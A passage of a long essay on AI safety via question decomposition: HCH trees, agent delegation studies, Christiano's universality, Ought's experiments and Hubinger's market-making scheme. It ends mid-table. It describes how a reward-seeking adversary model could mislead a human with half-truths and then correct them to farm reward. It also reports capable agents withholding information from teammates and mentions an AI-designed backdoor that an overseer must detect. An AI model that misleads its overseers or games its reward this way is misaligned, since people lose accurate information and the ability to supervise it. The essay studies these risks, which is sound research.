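The discussion of *AI safety via market making* included a small example of how answerers can go wrong when they lack context. A person in an HCH tree receives the question "What is 100 + 100?" and a budget of three. She asks the next person for 2 × 100, passing on a budget of two. He has not seen the original question and naturally treats doubling as addition, so he asks a third person for 100 + 100. The third person has reached the end of the budget and guesses 150. The wrong answer then goes back up the chain unchanged.

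Each rewording is reasonable by itself, but together they go in a circle. A bigger budget would not help if everyone kept rewording the question the same way, because the chain would get longer and still end in a guess. With no limit on the budget, any number would be consistent with the rules, since each person would only repeat the answer from below. The second person could have broken the circle if he had seen the question above his own.

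The usual protection against circular splitting is to require each sub-question to be smaller than the one it came from. This is easy to check when someone splits eight numbers into two groups of four, but much harder for a question such as which transit design is more useful, because there is no agreed measure of its size. Another protection is debate, in which two AI models argue in front of a human judge. An opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough to fit into the transcript.

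Orchestrators sometimes send out sub-questions that have drifted from the original. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that had to send each item to another agent to look up. The requests were lists of unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. Both arrangements scored 0.77 on facts from before the end of the models' training data. On newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the orchestrator 0.66, although the orchestrator's helpers could make more searches in total. Letting orchestrators choose whether to delegate did not help, as they scored 0.64.

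So delegation did the most damage where the orchestrator knew least, as an argument modelled on Hayek's would predict. An orchestrator that had never heard of a book often made a guess about it. One list included *The Night We Met*, a book published in 2026. GPT-5 asked its helper for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the helper correctly answered 2015. The helper could not see that the other items on the list were books. Single agents also made wrong guesses, but they could see the original request and the search results when they wrote the answer.

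Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5's score on recent figures for economic growth fell from 0.89 to 0.35 when it had to delegate, but in six of eight comparisons a small Qwen model did better when it had to delegate. All four models were from 2025, and newer ones may write better sub-questions.

Sometimes the orchestrator has the missing information but does not pass it on. In a system built by Srivastava and colleagues, an orchestrator interviews the client and another agent writes the code. They checked 292 builds for the name of the data field that holds an attached document. In 29 of them, the orchestrator had the name but never told the coding agent. One orchestrator wrote that the document's text was "whatever is in the input". The resulting program looked for the text under several wrong names, so it never read the contract it was meant to check. Most of the 29 builds came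 from a single task, reviewing documents for breaches of company rules. On that task, builds with the omission scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

Better engineering could probably keep the field name from being lost. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, another of the stronger models, never left it out, and the developers could give the coding agent the specification as a file. But the true loss is probably larger than 29 builds. The developers chose the field name because it is easy to search for in code, and it is much harder to count how often an orchestrator leaves out a rule or a remark by the client.

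An omission does less harm when the receiving agent can tell that something is missing. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of AI agents on office workflows, describes agents that delegated work on an article without sending the text. The receiving agent either stalled or asked for it. The helper looking up a song couldn't tell that anything was missing, because the question it received made sense on its own.

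When an asker knows exactly what it lacks, a question can also be the best way to tell an answerer what matters. Chu and Shen (2026) showed this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* with a repair manual. One agent has the manual, with 64 yes-or-no entries, and another has an error code. If the first agent does not know the code, it has to send all 64 entries, which takes 64 bits. If the second agent sends the code first, the code takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. In trials with manuals of 16 or 64 entries and a tight limit on message length, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, while sending entries without knowing the code gave it in 74. (The advantage disappeared when the researchers packed the manual into a more compact encoding.) Agents that volunteer information therefore need to know the question too.

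### Details lost on the way up

In another of Chu and Shen's examples, a customer has ordered one of two types of connector, and a warehouse has delivered one of the two. Each type is equally likely in each case. One agent knows what the customer ordered, and another knows what arrived. If an asker wants to know the probability that the delivery matches the order, each agent correctly replies 50%. The asker learns nothing from these replies, although the two agents could have found the answer by combining what they knew.

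*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) gives a formula for such losses. Let *M* be everything the sender has, *m* the message it sends, *Y* the answer the receiver is trying to reach, and *X* what the receiver already has. The loss is

I(*M*; *Y* | *X*) − I(*m*; *Y* | *X*),

where I(*M*; *Y* | *X*) is the amount that *M* would tell the receiver about *Y*, beyond what *X* already does. If the agent who knows the delivery has to decide, the type of connector ordered would tell it everything, which is worth 1 bit. The message "50%" is worth 0 bits, so the message has lost the whole bit.

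In the experiment, which added capacity and temperature to the checks, the best way of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. But combining probabilities lost nothing when three agents each had a separate sensor reading on the same machine, because each reading was evidence on its own. Summaries lose the most information when facts matter only in combination. A market would do no better in the connector example, since two traders who each think the chance is 50% will produce a price of 50.

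In a deep tree, each report is a summary of other summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost this way in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept a full record. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Relying on notes lost between 19% and 48% of what the models gained by keeping the full record. For every game, Liu had a note that stated all the rules within the limit, so lack of space was not the main reason for the loss.

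Passing the full record to a new agent did not reduce performance. Condensing the record into a note once did reduce it, and writing each note from the previous note reduced it further. In the games with the largest losses, letting the writer read the record of every earlier round recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the stronger models, without making the notes longer. The likely reason is that some details can't be understood until a later round, and by then the notes have left them out.

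Liu's agents acted one after another, so applying the result to reports that move up a tree relies on another analogy. If it holds, whoever writes the final report should read the original answers and not just the summaries. Ought's pointers would make that possible, but the reading would use much of the time that splitting was supposed to save.

Telling answerers to include whatever matters does not always prevent knowledge from being lost. In tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, when a web page refused access, single agents still got 73% of the affected items right, while orchestrators that had to delegate got 54%, in part because they received only their helpers' final answers and could not identify what had gone wrong. An instruction to report such failures raised GPT-5's score on recent growth figures from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's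 score from 0.73 to 0.64.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in a 2022 essay that people are bad at splitting problems, and that AI systems trained to imitate people will be bad at it too. He presented the essay as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were kinder.

Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He thought bureaucracies work badly because coordination is scarce, even though most bureaucrats are trying to help. He was therefore not persuaded by HCH's defenders, who reply that everyone in the tree would be trying to help. He gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who knew both would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had good reason to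 solve this problem for centuries, and they still have no general solution.

He also cited an experiment by Ought, in which people took turns at a programming puzzle. Each had a few minutes to work on it and add notes to a shared document. According to a participant, people spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone. This failure is weak evidence against splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones, because the participants worked one after another and had very little time. One of Wentworth's critics had predicted trouble before the experiment began, and would have been more hopeful about turns of 30 minutes.

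A participant in the discussion who had worked on hardware teams gave a better example of what splitting can lose. On those teams, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a chip problem might go away once someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. An orchestrator that sends the laser problem to a laser specialist will get back an answer about lasers, even when changing the algorithm would be better.

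The discussion concedes that some problems split well. An assembly line is a good way to split a production problem, and so is a competitive market with many interchangeable products. But people found these divisions case by case, and nobody has a method that finds one for every problem. Safety proposals that split every problem all the way down need such a method, since a single part that nobody can split well could spoil the result. The market example doesn't extend to every problem either. Tin mining and canning are separate trades because tin is a standard product that one firm can sell to another, but a city deciding about its bridges has no standard product to trade.

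The most direct reply to Wentworth was that firms obviously gain from dividing work. One critic said that nearly all start-ups that sell for over $100 million have more than 100 employees, and that companies would hardly hire so many people if it weren't profitable. Wentworth answered that hiring often results from success rather than causing it, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also said that firms were the wrong test, because a firm can leave a large part of the problem to one capable person, while factored cognition has to work when everyone has only a small task. This is a fair point about HCH, but it applies much less to an orchestrator, which can give a capable agent hours of work at a time.

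Other critics thought human organisations were a poor guide to HCH, because economic theories of why firms are inefficient mostly assume that people have different interests, and copies of one person would have the same interests. Wentworth replied that prices would be useful even among people with the same goals, because prices also carry information. Another participant supported this with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about who could do what. They trusted one another, but the talks wore everyone out. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, which ended most of the negotiation. This worked because the residents could estimate the risk of a walk or a meal with friends and had agreed on what that risk cost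 the house. Someone asking a question rarely has a similar way to put a value on facts.

If copies of one model fill every position in the tree, they also have an advantage over employees, because a developer has to teach the model an elaborate procedure for sharing knowledge only once. A company that wants a thousand people to follow such a procedure has to train all of them, and train their replacements when they leave.

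## The case that splitting can keep what is known

Defenders of question decomposition hope that a large enough tree could match the knowledge of any single AI system, however that system acquired it. Paul Christiano called this property universality. If HCH has it, a somewhat larger budget can restore anything lost by splitting a question into small pieces.

### Universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* starts from the worry that some kinds of reasoning may work well even though no team of people, however large, can follow them. Christiano describes what following them would require by comparing a question-answering system *A*, such as HCH, with any computation *C*, such as a chess program or a trained model.

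*A*'s beliefs are simply the answers it gives. *C* may never state a belief, so Christiano lets an observer infer its beliefs in any reasonable way. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win, for example, can infer from its moves that it expects Black to win from a certain position. Write E₁[*X*] and E₂[*X*] for what *A* and *C* expect some quantity *X* to be, and E for the observer's own expectations. Then *A* dominates *C* if, for every *X* and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

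E[*X* | Φ] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ].

Suppose *A* gives a bridge joint a 30% chance of slipping this year, while *C* behaves as if the chance were 60%. If *A* dominates *C*, an observer who learns both figures will settle on 30%, because *A* has already allowed for whatever led *C* to 60%. *C* may be right by luck, but the observer has no reason to expect it.

*A* is universal if it dominates every *C*. No system of fixed size can do that, so *A*'s budget may grow with *C* but should stay only slightly larger. In a reply to a reader, Christiano described the target as an idealised tree with a budget of *kn* that dominates one with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* above 1. If *k* were 3, a tree of 30,000 calls would know everything a tree of 10,000 calls could work out. For AI safety, this would mean that if a model designed a computer with a working backdoor, the tree overseeing the model would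 know about the backdoor.

Christiano's reasons for hope concern programs that search for a rule that fits past cases and then apply it to new ones. For example, the rule might be that Bob's eyes twitch when he bluffs at poker. HCH can check the rule against the same past hands. If it initially gives the rule a 1% chance of being true, and a true rule would fit 80% of hands while a false one would fit half, then finding that 32 of 40 hands fit raises that chance to about 96% by Bayes' theorem. Copies can then apply the rule to new hands. Together, these small steps recover what the program found.

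Other programs are harder to match. One might predict events by simulating every atom in a room, and HCH would have to work out which atoms make up Alice before it knew what the program implied about her. Another might fill in a huge table of numbers by some mathematical rule and read its forecast off one corner. HCH could tell from the program's record that the forecasts were good, but not what the rest of the table meant. Christiano hoped that finding the meaning would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called this speculative and worried most about opaque programs that "just work". Understanding why a tangled program succeeds may take vastly more computation than running it, in which case no constant *k* would be large enough.

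Christiano also expected people to behave badly if they were given arbitrary inputs, so each person in the tree would see only a restricted range of inputs. This restriction makes the tree safer, but it loses any skill that a person can use only on larger inputs.

Universality is mainly about what a system can infer from given data. If only a hospital porter knows that the emergency department will move, a system cannot infer it from traffic counts, however long it reasons. So even a proof that HCH is universal would leave much of Hayek's argument unanswered, because that argument was about facts of time and place.

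### A tree of copies and an economy

How well those facts reach the asker depends on how closely a tree resembles the economy Hayek described, and the two differ in at least four ways.

Hayek's shippers and merchants knew different things because they had led different lives, whereas copies of one model start with the same training. The lawyer and the business owner in Wentworth's example could be the same model, which has already learned contract law and only needs information about the business. But copies get different information as soon as they start work. One opens the depot records, another has a tool that reads the sensors on a bridge, and a third works for a hospital that keeps its plans private. In Li and colleagues' tests, the larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents failed even though all the agents had the same training.

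Models with the same training also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting a question does not supply facts a model lacks, though it helps the model say "I don't know". Splitting helped GPT-5.1 with a question about when the first branch of the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened. It hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro on a question that looks just as easy to split, about the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite.

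Hayek also thought local facts were too hard to send to a centre, but copies can easily send each other text. The helper that looked up a song called *The Night We Met* would probably have looked for the book if the orchestrator had attached the original list.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much such an attachment helps. They had 21 open models solve maths problems in a series of steps, each of which saw only the output of the step before. Google's gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of one set of problems in a single call, but 15.0% in a four-step version. When every step could also see the original problem, it solved 55.5%. Attaching the problem typically added about 17% to the text the models read. A dummy attachment with almost every word blanked out did not help. Where splitting had lowered the share of problems solved by more than five points, attaching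 the problem recovered a median of 63% of the loss.

Better instructions also recovered some of the loss. In a three-step version, one step had to list the problem's quantities and what it asked for. Working from that list, gemma-3-12B did 36.5 points worse than when every step could see the original problem. The gap fell to 7.0 points when Bu and colleagues told the model to include "every relationship stated between" the quantities. If only one step could see the original, the best choice was the step just after the one that dropped information.

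These were small models working on short problems. An asker can attach a five-line question to every sub-question, but ten years of maintenance logs may not fit into a copy's context, the text it can take in at once. Somebody then has to choose what to attach. Attaching half of a maths problem recovered almost nothing, so a poor choice may be little better than attaching nothing.

A third difference is that the asker in a tree does not need a complete plan. Suppose the copy at the top asks only what will happen to traffic if North Bridge closes. A second copy finds that traffic would divert towards South Bridge, asks a third about obstacles on that road, and learns of a low railway arch. It can then ask who drives tall vehicles, and so find the school coaches, which the copy at the top never thought of. This is a good answer to the complaint that a planner can find only what it suspects.

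It works because each question leads naturally to the next. But nothing about the bridges leads to the hospital's removal plans unless some copy thinks to ask about changes nearby. Each copy also has little time to learn from its mistakes. Someone who works on a problem for a year can abandon hundreds of bad sub-questions after seeing where they lead, but someone with 15 minutes may abandon only one or two.

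The last difference, which some of Wentworth's critics raised, is that copies share the same interests, so none gains anything by hiding or distorting a fact. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested whether shared interests are enough to make agents cooperate. They told agents to maximise their group's revenue and ensured that an agent lost nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the agents' communication and found that several capable models actively withheld information that they gained nothing by keeping.

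So removing the motive to hide facts does not ensure that agents share them, at least with models like o3, a 2025 model. When agents have different owners, they again have a motive to hide facts. A hospital may order its agent to say nothing about the emergency department until the hospital announces the move.

### Orders inside firms

Market economies contain a great deal of planning. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. A workman who moves from one department to another usually does so because his employer tells him to, not because prices have changed.

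Coase's answer was that using prices takes work. People have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer knows roughly what kind of work will come up but not which tasks will be needed when. An asker is often in that position, since the answer to one sub-question determines what to ask next.

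The same calculation applies to AI agents. Suppose an asker auctions a task among ten agents. Each reads a 300-word description and writes a 50-word bid, and the asker reads all the bids, so the auction takes 4,000 words of reading and writing. If the task itself takes 2,000 words, the auction triples the total. If the task takes 200,000 words, the auction adds 2%, which is offset if the winner needs 2% fewer words than the agent an orchestrator would have picked. Small sub-questions like those in an HCH tree are therefore the worst candidates for auctions.

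Coase also explained why one giant firm does not run everything. As a firm grows, each extra transaction tends to cost more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about the best use of resources. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside would cost as much as carrying it out on the market. These costs rise when the work is spread over a wide area, when it varies in kind and, as Hayek would have expected, when prices are likely to change.

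New technology can move the boundary between firms and markets in either direction. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by helping managers direct distant work, but noted that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing. AI can likewise reduce the cost of both writing instructions and haggling, so cheaper AI does not by itself favour orchestrators over markets.

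Herbert Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, thought that explaining organisations by costs of this kind left out much of what makes them work, including authority and employees' identification with their employer's goals. He proposed calling modern economies "organizational economies". *some ruminations from mars on organizations and informal jobs* (2020) reproduces a passage where he observes that most people in a modern economy are employees. Even the salesmen and purchasing agents among them are supposed to trade for the firm and not for themselves.

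The economist Nicolai Foss objected to this emphasis in *Simon on Hierarchy* (2006), complaining that Simon tended to rank hierarchy above markets. A count of employees shows that instruction can coordinate very large amounts of work, but not that it uses knowledge better than prices would. Firms also work under a discipline that Coase thought essential, because they can always go back to the open market if a manager organises something badly. An orchestrator faces a similar discipline only if its owner sometimes checks whether another arrangement would have done the job better.

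### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested factored cognition on people before language models were good enough to take their place. Goldhaber and Evans, in *solving math problems by relay*, give figures for relays like the one Wentworth cited. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at puzzles from the website Project Euler. One puzzle was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

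The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem started, while someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. But 15 of the problems had no more than five turns, so some of the failures were unfinished attempts. Goldhaber and Evans ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they thought practice might have improved the relays.

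The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a mistake in one line of code. Any player could read the line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the mistake. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. As factored cognition requires, a player could do that job without understanding the rest of the puzzle, but an earlier player first had to see that the puzzle needed such a test.

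In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting any interesting task had required extremely large trees of sub-questions. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question, the tree only has to establish whether to believe the answer.

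In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts had read all of it, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each time, both experts answered, and another judge had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could not falsify quotations.

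By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest expert. In one tree, 22 people worked on 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Good ways of splitting questions did not emerge from practice, so Ought's staff decided to design them.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design in which experts built the whole tree beforehand. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that had their own quotations, and a second expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step looked sound. The results cover 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments.

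| Form of the argument | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 | 0 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 | 2 | 65% |
| Claim split into smaller claims with quotations | 10 | 1 | 69% |

The figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a claim after it had the judgments. With two other reasonable cut-offs, the 69% falls to 59% and 55%. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the extra layer helped.

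One of the false claims was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. A true claim could fail for the same reason, when a reviewer's approval was clear from a whole paragraph but not from any single sentence. Knowledge was dispersed even within one short text, because no judge saw more than a few lines of it. Ought expected larger trees to cope better with this, but had not yet tried them.

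### Splitting by language models

Ought also trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to split questions itself. To estimate how many cells a tiny frog has, for example, the model should generate questions about the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first answer by the second. Its steps matched those of people 15% of the time.

Later models can do far more. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and call the model again on each piece. The method resembles Ought's pointers, and it handled texts more than ten times as long as the model could read at once. With GPT-5, it beat compaction, which condenses the text to make it fit, by a median of 26% across the benchmarks at comparable cost. This is some of the defenders'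 best evidence, because a model that can return to the original text may still find details that a summary would lose for good.

Recursion does not help every model. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that recursion improved Qwen3-Coder-480B's results, but that GPT-5 usually did better when it could search the text without calling itself. A model that already reads long texts well may gain little from splitting them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant sub-calls, long delays and excessive use of text.

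Models also don't reliably split questions well when they have helpers available. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a recent Qwen model used sub-agents only sporadically. They sometimes tried to read an entire document that exceeded their context limit, or handed a sub-agent the exact question they had received. The paper's explanation is that ordinary training teaches models very little about splitting, so it trains a model on examples of good splits. If that is right, some of the losses that critics blame on splitting occur because models have not yet learned to do it well.

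Even a perfect splitter would have to compete with a single agent that sees everything. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives the theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that several agents would pass among themselves. Since the agents derive *M* from *C*, it cannot hold more information about the answer:

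I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

An agent that makes the best use of *C* will therefore do at least as well as agents that work from *M*. Real models often don't make the best use of long texts, so recursive calls may still help. People may also prefer a slightly less accurate tree if they can check its steps, which was the purpose of HCH. But the inequality applies only if somebody has *C*. If a hospital and a coach company each keep their records private, no agent has *C*, and neither a larger tree nor a better model will help until they agree to share something.

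## Markets for judging answers

When a tree or an orchestrator returns an answer, the asker still has to decide how much to believe it. A market could help by paying for anything that would change the asker's mind.

### Market making

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme of this kind in 2020 and called it market making. In *AI safety via market making*, a developer trains two models with the help of one person. The predictor estimates what the person will believe at the end of the process. The adversary looks for the statement that would move the person's view furthest from that estimate. For a yes-or-no question, a run goes like this:

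1. The predictor reads the question and any statements so far, and gives a probability *p*ₜ that the person will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary adds a statement.
3. The predictor reads it and gives a new probability, *p*ₜ₊₁. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the probability stops changing.
4. The person reads all the statements and gives a final probability, *q*.

Training penalises the predictor for how far each of its estimates is from *q*, and rewards the adversary for how much each statement changes the estimate, |*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|.

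In the example of the city that must decide which bridge to close first, suppose the adversary has read all the relevant files but can state only one fact at a time. The predictor has seen the traffic counts and gives a 35% chance that the person will choose South Bridge. The adversary mentions the slipping joint, and the estimate rises to 65%. It rises to 80% when the adversary mentions the low railway arch, and to 85% after the emergency department's move is mentioned. No other fact the adversary can find changes the estimate. The person reads the three facts and also settles on 85%, so the predictor's first estimate was 50 points too low. After many such runs, the predictor should learn to make a first estimate close to the person's final one.

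The developer then discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer new questions. A probability comes without reasons, so Hubinger also described a version for open questions, in which the predictor writes the answer the person would finally give.

The adversary mentioned the arch because it expected this to change the person's mind, so nobody had to ask about coaches. But the adversary can only mention facts it has. If the hospital keeps its plans private, market making does not reveal them.

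### Where the price is

The price in this procedure is the predictor's current estimate, and no money changes hands. Hubinger got the idea from ordinary prediction markets, where a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a yes share costs $0.40 and a no share $0.60, and a trader with $100 can change how likely the event is. If she can raise its probability to 80%, her $100 buys 250 yes shares with an expected value of $200, so she expects a profit of $100. If she can lower it to 10%, she buys about 167 no shares with an expected value of $150 and expects a profit of $50. The further she can move the probability from the price, in either direction, the more she expects to make. So if the price stays at $0.40 while traders like her are in the market, they probably can't move the probability far from 40%.

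In a market for judging answers, traders bet on whether a certain person will end up believing a claim, and they can give that person arguments. A stable price then estimates what the person would believe after hearing every argument for and against. The predictor is the market maker, who posts the price, and the adversary is the trader.

Market making uses a very small market compared with Hayek's. It has only one trader, and the price is one model's forecast of one person's opinion, whereas the price of tin reflects the circumstances of many buyers, each of whom knows mainly their own.

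The adversary must also be myopic, meaning that it seeks to maximize only its reward for the current statement. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would not work, because a liar who planned ahead could break the information into tiny pieces and collect a payment for each. Such an adversary could also mislead the person first and correct the impression later. In the bridge example, the three facts earn it 0.50 in total. If it first used a half-truth to push the estimate down to 5%, then raised it to 85%, it would earn 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10.

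Hubinger did not see this as a reason to give up, since iterated amplification needs a kind of myopia too. He also thought that checking whether a model plans beyond one step would be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

Even a myopic adversary will mislead if that moves the estimate most. As a safeguard, it can then earn a reward for exposing its own false claim. If the claim shifted the estimate by 30 points, exposing it can earn about 30 points. To make exposure easier, Hubinger would save a copy of the adversary at each step. The adversary could later question that copy and inspect its internal workings for signs that the copy knew the claim was false. If exposure became reliable, the predictor would learn to ignore such claims, and the adversary would no longer earn anything by making them.

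### The sum of N numbers

One critic of market making thought it could handle only much easier questions than debate between two AI models could. The human judge of a debate only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the statements alone.

The critic's example was a list of *N* numbers and a person who can add only two at a time. The eight numbers in the tree described earlier add up to 38. In a debate, one model states that the halves add up to 17 and 21. If its opponent disputes the 21, the debate continues only on that half, then on one pair within it, and the judge settles the dispute by adding the pair. This takes three steps for eight numbers and 20 for a million. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the adversary's claim that one half adds up to 21, so the adversary has to show every addition,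 which means 7 for eight numbers and 999,999 for a million.

The critic compared this difference with one in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³.

- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It may be very hard to fill in a giant Sudoku, for example, but it is easy to check a completed one.
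- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. One winning line of play doesn't prove this, because the opponent might have replied differently, and the number of possible lines grows exponentially.

PSPACE includes all of NP and, researchers think, much harder problems. Debate reaches PSPACE because the opponent picks out the doubtful reply, so the judge follows only one line. Market making seemed to reach only NP, because the adversary has to give the person a complete proof. This comparison assumes perfect debaters, however. When Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced debate, they pointed out that it too reaches only NP if judges rely only on what they can verify themselves. Hubinger's follow-up, *Alignment proposals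 and complexity classes*, repeats this point.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own estimates. The person would accept only two kinds of argument. One is that a list of one number adds up to that number. The other is that a list adds up to *z* because the predictor gives *x* for its first half and *y* for its second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

Suppose the predictor gives 40 for the eight numbers. The adversary points out that the predictor itself gives 17 and 21 for the halves. The person adds these and answers 38, so the predictor is penalized for its mistake. If it gave the wrong sum for one of the halves, the adversary could catch it in the same way when somebody asked about that half. This continues down to single numbers, where the person can see the answer. An adversary can therefore exploit any predictor except one that gets every list right, and needs only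 one short argument to do so, however long the list is.

The tree of additions is still there, and the predictor has learned the answer at every point in it. The person splits lists by a rule that somebody worked out beforehand. On a question like this, the market therefore depends on question decomposition and does not replace it.

Hubinger then proved that market making with such citations reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If statements may also contain pointers, it reaches every problem that a computer is guaranteed to finish solving. For about a week, the pointer-free version had a stronger proven result than amplification based on HCH, until *Weak HCH accesses EXP* showed that amplification also reaches EXP.

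These proofs assume models that play perfectly and a person who follows the right strategy. One reader objected that no physical machine can play perfectly on such hard problems, so arguments about perfect play can't establish that a real system is safe. Another answered that it is still worth knowing what a method would do in the ideal case, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it would provably succeed with unlimited data. The UK's AI Security Institute still takes this approach. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* examines when methods of supervising stronger AI have good equilibria and how to limit their errors.

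### Circular support and hidden coins

One of the critic's two main objections to letting the adversary cite the predictor was that the person would be trusting answers they cannot check. Early in training, many of the predictor's answers are wrong, and an adversary that cites them will lead the person to reward more wrong answers. Small errors also add up. If each addition has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the tree for eight numbers is entirely right 93% of the time, but a tree for 1,024 numbers is entirely right only about once in 29,000 attempts.

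With arithmetic, training may correct this from the bottom up. A half-trained predictor will be more reliable on short lists, so a person who understands the system will give more weight to arguments that cite them. But most questions have no obvious equivalent of a shorter list, and then citations can be circular. For example, the predictor might output both 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2. The adversary can justify each by citing the other, and the algebra connecting them is valid. HCH has the same problem, as in the earlier chain that returned 150 for 100 + 100.

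Hubinger thought that a person could in theory insist on smaller steps for any claim that a computer can settle. The critic found this no more practical than the claim that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward for an AI system. Circles may be rare in practice, because there are many ways to argue for a true answer and these are unlikely to all fail together. Both wanted experiments on this.

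Another participant also suggested a market-like remedy for debate. Debaters would give up some of their score each time they asked the judge to look further into a claim, and the judge would ignore any claim that had only circular support. An honest debater can bear these losses because the argument eventually reaches something the judge can check, whereas a dishonest one keeps losing score without reaching that point.

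The critic's other objection was that training might never settle on the truth, even without circles. Suppose 100 coins have landed with 60 heads. The models have access to all the coins, but the person sees only ten and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random and six are heads, the person's final estimate is 6 + 90/2 = 51. Even if the predictor can work out that the answer is 60, it has to predict the person's final estimate, so it gives about 51.

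For training to settle on the truth, the predictor would have to estimate 60 from the start and stay there whatever the adversary did, but then the adversary would earn nothing. If the adversary reveals random coins and the predictor adapts to this, each coin shifts the estimate by about half a head, so the adversary earns steadily from an arrangement that keeps the person badly informed.

Hubinger replied that such an adversary would not be myopic in his sense, because it would be considering how its own habits had shaped the predictor. The critic asked how to train the right kind of adversary. Hubinger admitted that ordinary short-sighted training only avoids pushing models towards planning, and that an extra constraint would be needed. He said it was "pretty unknown" whether his proposed checks could supply one.

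### A test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making on 16 language models. Each model played both market maker and trader. The market maker answered a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader saw this answer and wrote one sentence to raise or lower the probability as much as possible, "without making up information". The market maker then read the trader's arguments and answered again. A run ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten answers.

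The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final answers. They used TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Scruples (everyday dilemmas from advice forums), CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge questions), and two sets of moral judgements from ETHICS. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
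|---|---|---|---|---|---|
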